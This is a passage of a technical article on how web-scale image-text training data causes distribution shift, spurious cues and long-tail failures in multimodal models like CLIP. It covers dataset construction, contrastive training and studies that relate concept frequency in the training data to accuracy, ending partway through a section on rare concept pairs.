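# Distribution Shift and Spurious Correlations from Web-Scale Training Data in Multimodal Models

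## How multimodal models learn from web data, and two ways the data misleads them

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that handles images and text together. Some score how well a picture and a sentence match, some answer written questions about a picture, and some generate a picture from a description. They are trained on images from the web, each paired with the text that a web page attaches to it, in datasets of hundreds of millions to a hundred billion pairs. People wrote that text for purposes other than training models, so the pairs show some things constantly and others almost never, and they bring together things that need not go together, such as cows and grass. A model trained on them can fail on images unlike its training images. It can also answer correctly by relying on a misleading cue, then fail when the cue no longer matches the right answer. To find out whether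 a particular failure comes from the training data, one needs to know where the data comes from and how training uses it.

### Where the pairs come from

Most public collections begin with Common Crawl, an organisation that has copied web pages since 2008 and publishes a snapshot of about 3 billion pages roughly every month. In a web page's code, the IMG tag for an image may include alt-text, which browsers display when they cannot show the image. Screen readers read this text aloud to people who cannot see the image, and search engines use it to index the page. An image and its alt-text make one pair.

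*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisation LAION turned this raw material into a public training set. LAION dropped texts of fewer than five characters and images under 5 kilobytes. It then used CLIP, an existing OpenAI model, to score how well each remaining image and text matched, and discarded English pairs scoring below 0.28 and all other pairs scoring below 0.26. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion images, so an earlier model's scores determined what later models would learn from. Of the remaining 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion are in English and 2.26 billion are in more than 100 other languages. The software detected no language in the other 1.27 billion, often because the text was only the name of a product or place.

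Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, returned to Common Crawl for a larger and less selected pool. All snapshots from 2014 to 2022 contained about 88 billion candidate pairs of image address and alt-text. The team tried to download 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion. They removed the 19% that contained unsafe content and another 3% that were near-copies of images in common test sets, which would have made later test results unreliable. A random sample of the rest became CommonPool, with 12.8 billion pairs. DataComp is a competition in which the training code is fixed and participants choose the training data. The organisers' best selection, DataComp-1B, has 1.4 billion pairs.

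The companies keep their collections private. Google's WebLI holds 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages, though the PaLI model trained only on the best-scoring tenth (*PaLI*, 2022). *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 100 billion pairs and added page titles as text. For CLIP, OpenAI searched the web for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each, which limited the number of pairs on the most common subjects (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). OpenAI never published the dataset, but LAION-400M is a public imitation of it (Qu and Xie, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, 2025). Researchers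 who want to relate a model's errors to its data often have to work with such a substitute.

| Corpus | Size | Selection | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's training set | 400 million pairs | 500,000 search terms, at most 20,000 pairs each | Radford and colleagues |
| LAION-400M | 400 million pairs | Common Crawl, CLIP score of at least 0.3 | Qu and Xie |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion pairs | Common Crawl, CLIP score of at least 0.28 (English) or 0.26 | Schuhmann and colleagues |
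| CommonPool | 12.8 billion pairs | Common Crawl, without unsafe content and near-copies of test images | Gadre and colleagues |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion pairs | Filtered from CommonPool | Gadre and colleagues |
| WebLI | 10 billion images | Public web, 109 languages | *PaLI* |
| WebLI-100B | 100 billion pairs | Public web, without harmful images and personal data | Wang and colleagues |

A dataset's size is a poor guide to what its texts contain. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) calls captions of this kind "short, formulaic, and noisy". When Schuhmann and colleagues searched LAION-5B for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset, the first result was captioned "sun snow dog". Languages are also represented very unevenly. *DanQing* (2026), which presents a new Chinese dataset, notes that LAION-400M and DataComp are mostly English and that earlier Chinese datasets lag behind in both scale and quality.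 Even in WebLI-100B, which has 100 billion pairs, languages such as Telugu, Swahili and Maori each make up between 0.001% and 0.267% of the data.

### Contrastive training, step by step

CLIP is the standard example of a contrastive model, one that learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors (lists of numbers). Radford and colleagues first trained a network to write out each caption word for word. It learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a network that predicted only which words the caption contained, in any order. Replacing prediction with matching, where the network works out which caption in a batch belongs to which image, made learning another four times more efficient.

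Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs; for CLIP, $N$ was 32,768. An image encoder, written $\phi$, turns each image $x_i$ into a vector, and a text encoder, $\psi$, turns each caption $t_i$ into a vector of the same length. After scaling all vectors to length 1, the program multiplies every image vector with every caption vector. Each product is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. (The CLIP scores that LAION used as a threshold are these similarities.) A batch of CLIP's size yields over a billion similarities, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. Training then adjusts both encoders so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the true pairs stand out:

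$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{e^{\phi(x_i)^\top\psi(t_i)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\phi(x_i)^\top\psi(t_j)/T}}\;-\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln\frac{e^{\phi(x_j)^\top\psi(t_j)/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\phi(x_i)^\top\psi(t_j)/T}}$$

In the first half, each fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for a given image, out of all captions in the batch. The second half does the same for the right image given a caption. The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the model separates close scores. In a batch of three, for example, an image might have similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 with the other two. At $T = 0.07$, where CLIP's training started, the right caption gets a probability of 77% and contributes 0.26 to the sum. A model that gave every combination the same similarity would assign each caption a probability of $1/N$, and each half of the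 loss would be $\ln N$, or 10.4 for CLIP's batch.

Because the formula contains no term for what an image shows, any feature that separates the right caption from the others in the batch lowers the loss. If captions with the word "cow" nearly always accompany pictures with grass, the model can use the grass to match them, except in batches where a second grassy picture has a different caption, such as one about sheep. Rare subjects are also hard to learn, because a word that occurs in only a handful of pairs hardly ever enters a batch, and training seldom adjusts the encoders in response to it.

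A trained contrastive model can sort images into classes that nobody trained it on, a use known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for every class, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel". The text encoder turns these into vectors, the image encoder does the same with the image, and the answer is the class with the highest similarity:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \; \phi(x)^\top\psi(y_k)$$

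where $y_k$ is the text for class $k$. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% in this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. The previous attempt at the same feat had reached 11.5%. The wording matters. One-word captions are rare in CLIP's training data, so a bare class name is an unusual input. It can also be ambiguous: ImageNet has one class for cranes that fly and another for cranes on building sites. Putting the name into "a photo of a ..." raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 such phrasings added a further 3.5.

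In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) describe a drawback of zero-shot use. Because the model isn't trained on the task itself, there is no stage at which someone would correct what it picked up from the web before it reaches the user.

### Models that write and models that draw

A generative vision-language model takes images as input and answers in text. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into an image encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. Open models such as LLaVA and Molmo use a pretrained encoder from CLIP. A connector converts the encoder's output into vectors like those the language model uses for words, so the language model can process an image much as it processes text. The developers then train the connector and the language model on conversations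 and questions about images. Because the language model receives the image only through the encoder, gaps in what the encoder learned from image-text pairs on the web can lead to errors in the answers.

In late fusion, developers add images to a finished language model. In early fusion, which has recently become more common, they mix images and text from the first training step. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, compared the two and also found that plain text is a poor substitute for captioned images. In a model with 300 million parameters, a token of plain text (a word or part of one) improved caption prediction about 1.3% as much as a token of caption data. The model was small, and predicting captions differs from answering questions, but the result gives little reason to expect that more text will make up for missing images.

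Text-to-image models learn from the same pairs in the opposite direction, from caption to picture. Stable Diffusion, for example, learned from subsets of LAION-5B, including its 2.32 billion English pairs.

### Distribution shift and spurious correlation

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Often the new data comes from another domain, meaning images of a different style or source, such as sketches instead of photographs or X-rays from a different hospital. The data can also differ only in its proportions, or in its text, as with CLIP's bare class names. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used images from twenty camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. Systems trained on images from some of the locations recognised animals poorly at the others, although the cameras and the task stayed the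 same.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and an answer that holds in the training data but not in general, and the feature is called a spurious cue. Exact definitions differ. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) defines a correlation as spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Sarridis and colleagues require that the feature have no causal relation to the answer. The two definitions give different results for an example that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues discuss in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a tube in an X-ray predicts a collapsed lung, probably at every hospital. But whether a correlation is safe to rely on depends on where the model is used. A model that relies on tubes may pass tests at new hospitals and still be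 useless in an emergency department, where nobody has treated the patient yet.

A gap in the data means that the model has seen too few examples of something to recognise it. A spurious cue can arise even when there are plenty of examples, if a side feature accompanies the correct answer so regularly that the model can answer from that feature alone. Test images from the same source as the training images tend to hide both faults, because they have the same gaps and correlations. A distribution shift exposes both faults, but a wrong answer alone doesn't show which one caused it.

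In an invented example adapted from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a training set has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels.

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 475 | 25 |
| Camels | 25 | 475 |

A rule that uses only the background (grass means cow, sand means camel) gets 950 of the 1,000 photographs right, or 95%. Suppose a second rule uses the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time on any background. Training that minimises the average error therefore tends to favour the background rule. If the proportions are reversed, so that 475 of the cows stand on sand and 475 of the camels on grass, the shape rule still scores 90%, but the background rule drops to 5%.

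The table also has a gap, since it contains only 25 cows on sand. A strong correlation always implies a shortage of counterexamples, but correcting a correlation and filling a gap call for different additions. Doubling the collection in the same proportions would give 50 cows on sand and leave the background rule 95% accurate. Adding 450 cows on sand and 450 camels on grass would reduce its accuracy to 50%, the same as chance. If the set instead had only three photographs of yaks, adding more yaks on almost any background would be a sensible start. Nobody has filled in such a table for a web corpus, and captions seldom mention the grass even when they mention the cow.

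### The same failures before web-scale models

Researchers had already seen both problems in classifiers trained on much smaller, labelled datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, recreated the cow-and-camel situation with birds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds onto land backgrounds. The resulting dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images, of which 56 show a waterbird on land. A standard network classified every training image correctly, including those 56, without learning to disregard the background. On new images, it was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 60.0% of the time for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

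In medical imaging, a misleading cue arose unintentionally. Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed it, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A network could identify which of the two sources an image came from in more than 99.9% of cases, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) The pneumonia network reached 0.931 on new images from these two sources and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. The researchers then varied the proportion of images showing pneumonia at each source. With 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on Indiana's. With 9.9%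 at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on their images and 0.641 on Indiana's. Indiana's figures are rough because it supplied only 39 cases of pneumonia. Still, because the researchers changed the proportions themselves, the experiment is stronger evidence that the imbalance caused the failure than a correlation would be.

To test how ImageNet classifiers handle a change of domain, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, collected ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketch-like images with the same classes as ImageNet's validation photographs. Networks of that period relied more on texture than people do, and sketches have little texture. Radford and colleagues report that a standard classifier made five times as many mistakes on seven sets of unfamiliar images, including sketches, as on ImageNet itself. Zero-shot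 CLIP narrowed the difference by up to 75%, more than its ordinary accuracy would predict. The researchers had reason to expect this, because a model that never trained on ImageNet cannot exploit correlations peculiar to ImageNet. They also cautioned that a model can still exploit correlations that appear in both the web data and the test, and that the test will not reveal them. This caution applies to every model trained on web data since.

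### The order of a diagnosis

If a multimodal model in a farm's monitoring system reports camels whenever the cattle are on a beach, the diagnosis starts with an audit of the training data. If the developer keeps that data private, the audit can use a public substitute. A text search can count how many captions mention cows, how many mention camels, and how many mention cows together with sand. It works without training a model, but it misses whatever the captions leave out.

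A single striking error may be an accident, so the next step is to measure accuracy under shift, using images of cattle in unfamiliar places and styles. If accuracy drops, researchers can test for cues by changing the background behind the same cow and checking whether the answer changes. They have to examine the data to choose which cues to test. Zech and colleagues had to go through images by hand to discover that two departments of one hospital used different makes of machine, one of which stored its images with the colours inverted.

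A model can also fail on a subject that is scarce in its training data without the scarcity being the cause. Other possible causes are worth ruling out before blaming the training pairs, such as an image too small to show the animal, an ambiguous class name or an error in the language model. The choice of remedy depends on which causes remain, and on whether whoever is fixing the model can retrain it or only adjust a finished one. The last step is to check the system in use, since the next beach may differ from all the images in the test.

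## Counting how often a concept appears in the training data

An audit of training data starts by counting the image-text pairs that show the concept the model gets wrong. In a labelled dataset such as ImageNet, the labels provide this count. Web pairs have only alt-text, which may not name what the image shows. A photograph of a yak, for example, may have the caption "our trip to Ladakh". In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched captions and images separately and then compared the results. They wanted to know how closely a model's accuracy on a concept follows its concept frequency, the number of training pairs in which the concept appears.

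### From a list of concepts to a count

The procedure has four steps.

1. List the concepts. The team took them from 27 existing tests of multimodal models: class names from 17 classification tests, and nouns from the captions and prompts of two retrieval tests (finding the image for a caption, or the reverse) and eight image-generation tests. "A man is wearing a hat" yields "man" and "hat". After dropping concepts with fewer than five test examples, they had 4,029.
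2. Index the captions. A program picks out the nouns in every caption, reduces them to their dictionary form, so that "yaks" becomes "yak", and stores for each word a list of the captions that contain it. For a concept of several words, it keeps the captions that are on all the words' lists.
3. Tag the images. RAM++, a model that can tag images from any list of concepts, estimates how likely each concept is to be in each image. To help it, the team supplied a short description of every concept, written by GPT-4. An image counts as showing the concept if the estimate reaches 0.7.
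4. Intersect the two. A pair adds to a concept's frequency only if both its caption and its image contain the concept.

Suppose 600 captions in a corpus contain the word "yak" and RAM++ finds yaks in 500 images, but only 350 image-caption pairs meet both conditions. The concept frequency is then 350. Some of the other 250 captions may accompany pictures of yak-wool jumpers, and some of the other 150 images may have captions about Ladakh. Neither kind of pair does much to help a model connect the word "yak" with the animal's appearance.

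Mismatches between images and captions are common. Udandarao and colleagues called a pair misaligned if its image and caption shared none of the 4,029 concepts. As a check, they manually reviewed 200 random pairs from each of four corpora and marked those whose caption was irrelevant to the image.

| Corpus | Misaligned, by program | Misaligned, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (cleaned alt-text) | 16.8% | 18.0% |
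| CC-12M (larger, less strictly cleaned) | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M (photographs from Flickr) | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| LAION-Aesthetics (LAION images chosen for their looks) | 14.3% | not checked |
| LAION-400M | 5.3% | 7.0% |

Samples of 200 have a margin of error of several points, so the two columns agree about as well as one could hope. Flickr users often write about the occasion instead of describing the picture, and nobody filtered YFCC-15M for text quality. LAION-400M probably does best because LAION discarded pairs with low CLIP scores, but 5.3% of it is still 22 million pairs.

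The accuracy of the count depends on the tagger. The team preferred RAM++ to CLIP and an object detector because the latter two did poorly on fine distinctions, such as species of bird. The strictest of the three thresholds they tried, 0.7, makes tags more trustworthy but misses some images that do show the concept. Tagging LAION-400M would take about 2,070 hours on a single graphics processor. The team published its counts, so an auditor can look up any of the 4,029 concepts.

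### How accuracy rises with frequency

The study covered 34 models and the five corpora in the table. Ten of the models were contrastive models trained on CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M or LAION-400M, and the other 24 were text-to-image models trained on LAION-Aesthetics. For each model, the researchers grouped the concepts by frequency and averaged the model's performance within each group. The averages form a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of frequency, so performance rises by a similar amount each time frequency increases tenfold.

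The pattern held for classification and retrieval, for three ways of wording the prompt, and for counts based on captions alone or images alone. The evidence is weaker for text-to-image models. Automatic scores followed the same pattern, but existing human ratings did so inconsistently. The team therefore had Stable Diffusion generate images of 360 public figures and asked six volunteers to compare them with real photographs. Likeness also improved with the logarithm of the number of captions naming the person.

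The averages for some of the contrastive models show how steep the line is. Each column heading is the number of training pairs counted for a concept.

| Corpus and model | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B/16 | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
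| LAION-400M, ViT-B/32 | 47.4% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

ResNet and ViT are types of image encoder, and ViT-L is larger than ViT-B. From the 1–10 column to the last, accuracy rises by 6 to 10.5 points per tenfold increase in concept frequency, depending on the model.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the rate is 8 points and that a model recognises 40% of yaks after training on 1,000 images of them. Its expected accuracy after $n$ images is

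$$\text{accuracy}(n) = 40 + 8\,\log_{10}\frac{n}{1000}$$

With 10,000 images of yaks, the model would reach 48% accuracy, with 100,000 images 56%, and with a million 64%. Each tenfold increase adds 8 points, so reaching 80% would take 100 million images of yaks, a quarter of the size of LAION-400M. This is the "exponential data" of the paper's title. The trend must flatten eventually because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and in two of the smaller corpora accuracy dips for the most frequent concepts. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that this happens because many very frequent words are ambiguous ("watch", "bear", "fly") or cover very different things ("dog").

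The title also puts "zero-shot" in quotation marks, on the argument that models do well on concepts that appeared in their training data. But in the first column of the table, the larger LAION-400M model gets 60.4% on concepts for which the procedure found no pairs, slightly more than on those with one to ten. Either the procedure missed some pairs, or the model generalized from related concepts. The columns hold different concepts for different corpora, so comparisons between rows need care. Still, every accuracy in the CC-3M row is lower than those of the LAION-400M models on concepts with no pairs found. One can't predict accuracy well from a concept's frequency without also knowing the model and the rest of its corpus.

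Udandarao and colleagues ran two controls. A frequent concept is more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, which could raise accuracy by itself. They therefore examined a model trained on a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, with the 50 million of its 200 million pairs most similar to test images removed. Accuracy dropped substantially but still rose with the logarithm of frequency. According to the paper's appendix, the pruning was based on similarity to ImageNet's validation images, so the control is weaker for the other tests. The second control used models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million generated images with generated captions and a different mix of concepts from the web's. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of frequency there too.

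### The long tail, and a test made of it

Accuracy grows so slowly with frequency that the number of rare concepts matters. Over two-thirds of the concepts in the study were almost negligibly frequent relative to the size of the corpus. A few concepts make up much of the data, and the rest form a long tail.

The same concepts tend to be rare across web datasets. The correlation of concept frequencies between pairs of datasets ranged from 0.63 (CC-3M and LAION-400M) to 0.97 (CC-12M and YFCC-15M), although their collectors used different sources and filters. Collecting more web pages is therefore likely to add mostly examples of concepts that are already common. Capping the number of examples of common concepts still leaves rare ones with few. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) examined the statistics of MetaCLIP, a dataset that follows CLIP's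 limit of 20,000 image-text pairs per search term. The average term had about 1,200 pairs, and more than half had fewer than 50. A concept can also exceed the cap when search terms overlap, as "sneaker" and "running shoes" do.

Udandarao and colleagues built Let It Wag to test models directly on rare concepts. It contains 130,000 photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts in LAION-400M, including eggnog, the worm snake and several models of aircraft. Half of these concepts have fewer than 100 matched image-text pairs. To reduce overlap with existing training sets, the team collected images that three search services dated after January 2023. They then removed duplicates and checked the labels by hand.

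All 40 contrastive models tested did worse on the Let It Wag photographs than on ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 37.9% on Let It Wag. The gap was smaller for the strongest models. The largest model trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, scored 80.1% and 63.5%, and a ViT-H/14 trained on a filtered DataComp set scored 83.4% and 71.9%. Among the high-capacity models, Let It Wag accuracy was 1.58 points higher for each additional point on ImageNet.

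That slope is good news, but its cause is hard to identify. The best models were larger, but they had also trained on more data or on better-selected data. They also have less room to improve on ImageNet, partly because some of its classes are nearly impossible to tell apart. Whatever the reason, a later model may recognize a concept that a 2021 model could not, so an auditor should test the model at hand before relying on an old list of failures.

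### The name in the prompt

Parashar and colleagues counted concepts using only captions, which for LAION-400M meant downloading 60 gigabytes of text instead of 10 terabytes of images. They asked ChatGPT for other names for each concept and searched for captions containing any of the names. They then used Llama 2 to discard captions about something else, such as "Tiger shark swimming in water" when counting tigers. They adjusted the definitions they gave Llama 2 until more than 85% of the captions it kept in a small sample were about the right concept.

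They found the same long tail of rare concepts, and models were less accurate on them. CLIP classifies 60 to 80% of ImageNet's images correctly overall, but fewer than 10% in each of more than ten classes, including the night snake. GPT-4V, a commercial chatbot of the time, also failed to recognise the night snake. A model trained on LAION-400M had an average accuracy of 55.2% on the rarest fifth of ImageNet's classes and 64.8% on the others. For a model trained on LAION-2B, the figures were 61.0% and 68.0%, so the gap was 7 points instead of 9.6.

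Some errors come from the name used for a class. ImageNet has a class called "cash machine", but LAION's captions use "ATM" ten times as often. When Parashar and colleagues replaced every class name with its most frequent synonym, average accuracy over eight tests rose from 62.6% to 66.0% without any retraining. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.6% on flowers, but only from 62.9% to 63.6% on ImageNet. The method requires synonyms that don't also fit another class. For example, ChatGPT suggested "big cat" for "tiger", which is too close to ImageNet's "tabby cat". Without a filter against such names, accuracy on breeds of cats and dogs fell from 88.8% to 39.9%.

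The effect extends to image generation. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced an apple with thorns when prompted for a "thorn apple", which is a flower, but it generated the flower correctly when prompted for "datura", another name for the same plant.

This experiment changes only the name, not the model or the images, so it takes little work and should come early in a diagnosis. If a common synonym corrects the answer, the model had learned what the thing looks like and lacked only the connection to the rarer word, so collecting more pictures would be a poor use of money. For the same reason, a count that combines all synonyms can make a concept look well covered when the name in the prompt barely appears in the captions.

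### Whether rarity is the cause

The correlation between frequency and accuracy is measured across concepts that also differ in other ways. For example, a rare species of sparrow would be hard to tell from other sparrows even if it were common.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, most directly challenged the link between concept frequency and accuracy. They compared the frequencies of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the accuracy of 41 contrastive models on each class. The correlation was weak, and weaker still in models with more training data. Classifiers trained on labels depended more on frequency. The researchers attribute much of the difference to how contrastive training works. A batch of 1,024 pairs from their ImageNet-based dataset contains only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so a rare class isn't compared with every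 common one at each step. When they showed an ordinary classifier a random selection of the classes at each step, its bias towards frequent classes shrank to about that of a contrastive model trained with simple captions.

Twenty-nine ImageNet classes occur fewer than ten times in YFCC-15M. A model trained on that corpus recognised 12 of them at least half the time. The potter's wheel and the curly-coated retriever each occur once, but the model recognised the potter's wheel 72% of the time and the retriever 6%. A potter's wheel resembles little else in ImageNet, whereas the model has to tell the retriever apart from many other breeds of dog. Some of the 29 classes may occur more often than counted, since a caption search misses images whose text doesn't name the class.

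The two studies conflict less than it seems. Udandarao and colleagues drew their trend lines through averages of many concepts, which hide the variation between individual concepts that Wen and colleagues examined. When Wen and colleagues also averaged by frequency, rare classes again did worse, with a wide spread around the mean. They also found a stronger dependence on frequency for bird and flower species and for satellite images, which Udandarao and colleagues included and ImageNet mostly lacks. Frequency therefore predicts average performance across a hundred rare concepts fairly well, but is a poor predictor of performance on any one of them.

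Tagging errors could also make low counts and low accuracy go together, even if frequency had no effect. RAM++ may overlook things that are hard to see, which would give them low counts, and a contrastive model may fail on them for the same reason. Counts from captions avoid this error and show the same trend, but they have other errors. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure how many relevant pairs a caption search misses, because no web corpus has true labels to compare with.

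To separate rarity from difficulty, one has to change the frequencies and train again. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, did so with a filtered part of DataComp containing 130 million pairs. They sorted the images into clusters of similar pictures, such as tennis or the sea, and decided how many to draw from each cluster in every pass through the data:

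$$S_i = T\,\frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the size of cluster $i$, $S_i$ the number of samples drawn from it, and $T$ the total number drawn. The clusters keep their natural proportions when $\alpha = 1$ and contribute equally when $\alpha = 0$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a cluster a thousand times as large as another contributes only about four times as many samples. An $\alpha$ above 1 gives small clusters less than their natural share. Each model in the comparison was trained on 106 million samples in total.

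| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Let It Wag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.4 | 38.2% | 19.6% |
| 0.6 | 36.9% | 17.5% |
| 0.8 | 36.4% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 33.8% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 5.1% |

Accuracy on the rare concepts rises when small clusters get a larger share and falls sharply when they get a smaller one. The concepts and their difficulty are the same in every row, so difficulty can't explain the change. In a longer run with 640 million samples, setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 raised accuracy on Let It Wag from 36.2% to 46.5% and on ImageNet from 66.2% to 69.2%. The small clusters grew only by repeating existing images. This is the best evidence so far that frequency itself affects accuracy. It doesn't show how much more often a model must see a concept for a given gain in accuracy, because Liang and colleagues changed whole clusters and did not report how many more times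 the model saw each of the 290 concepts.

When the size of a training set is fixed, adding examples of some subjects means removing examples of others. The rebalanced model scored 14.5 points higher on North American birds and 9 points lower on makes of car than a model trained on a random half of the data. Anyone who rebalances a corpus should check performance on the subjects that became less frequent.

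Other researchers have also built rebalancing into training. Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, labelled 128 million image-text pairs from the web with the concepts they contain, so that developers can choose the mix of concepts in each batch. They report gains on tests of rare concepts. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), which presents an open generative vision-language model, selected 85 million training images by giving more weight to those with rare concepts. It matched images to a list of concepts by vector similarity, so the selection did not depend on captions.

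Generative vision-language models need a second count, covering the data they are trained on after their image encoder is finished. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, found that LLaVA-1.5 classified at most 47.6% of ImageNet's images correctly, although its CLIP encoder alone reached 74.8%. A simple classifier applied to LLaVA-1.5's internal vectors reached 77.1%, so the vectors still contained the information needed to identify the classes, but the model had too little training in naming them. It was more accurate on classes that appeared often in its later training data, and further training on ImageNet raised its accuracy to 85.7%. Counting concepts only in the encoder's image-text pairs would have missed the gap between LLaVA-1.5 and its encoder.

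For text-to-image models, some researchers look for a threshold instead of a slope. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) defines the imitation threshold as the smallest number of training images after which a model can recognisably imitate a concept, such as a celebrity or a painter's style. Training a separate model for every possible number of images would cost too much, so the paper compares concepts that appear at different frequencies in the training data of one existing model. A threshold is compatible with a smooth average, because if some faces become recognisable after fewer images than others, the share of successful portraits will rise gradually with frequency.

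All these counts cover one concept at a time. Qu and Xie found that accuracy on a common object also depends on what appears beside it, and *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) extends the study of frequency to combinations of concepts.

### When the corpus is closed

The high correlations between corpora give some reason to trust counts from a public substitute. Parashar and colleagues found that OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private, also did worse on classes that are rare in LAION. Public counts can suggest which concepts are likely to be scarce in private data, but they don't show how many images of each concept the developer had, and a correlation of 0.63 allows for many exceptions.

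If a model's weights are available but its training data is not, the weights may still provide some evidence of how often a concept appeared in the data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how well a linear function can turn a language model's vector for a subject into the vector for a related fact, such as France into Paris. The function works better when the two terms often occurred together in the training text. The researchers used such measurements to train a regression that predicts how often a model had seen a term, and it had low error even on a different model with different training data. They worked only with text, so an auditor of an image model would first have to validate the method on an image model whose training data is public.

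An auditor who can see only the model's answers can still build a small version of Let It Wag by collecting recent photographs of the suspect concept and its closest relatives, in equal numbers, and checking them by hand. Asking about each photograph under both the rare name and the common one shows whether the model fails on the name or on the image. If it fails under every name and the concept is rare in a public corpus, it is reasonable to suspect that its training data contained too few examples. That suspicion is weaker if the developer also buys licensed photographs or commissions captions, because public counts don't include them.

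## Finding the combinations and facts that captions leave out

The words "rifle" and "muffin" each occur more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M's captions, but seldom in the same one. A model may recognise each object and still fail on a picture that shows them together. Counting pairs of concepts can reveal this problem, which counting single concepts would miss. Captions that name the objects in a picture still rarely mention facts such as which of two animals is on the left or how many birds are on a wire, so an audit for such facts has to search for the words that express them.

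### Pairs that seldom meet

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two concepts occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(A,B)=\ln\frac{p(A,B)}{p(A)\,p(B)}$$

Here $p(A)$ is the share of captions that mention $A$, and $p(A,B)$ is the share that mention both. Suppose that, out of a million captions, 10,000 mention $A$ and 5,000 mention $B$. If the two were unrelated, 0.5% of the captions that mention $A$, or 50, would also mention $B$. If an audit finds 500 captions that mention both, ten times the expected number, the PMI is $\ln 10$, or about +2.3. If it finds only 5, the PMI is about −2.3.

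PMI is erratic for rare words. Two words that each occur in ten of the million captions would have a PMI of +9.2 if they shared a single caption. Qu and Xie therefore kept only words that occur more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M. That left 21,718 words, which can form 236 million pairs. The dataset has only about 400 million captions, so making every pair common by collecting more data is impractical.

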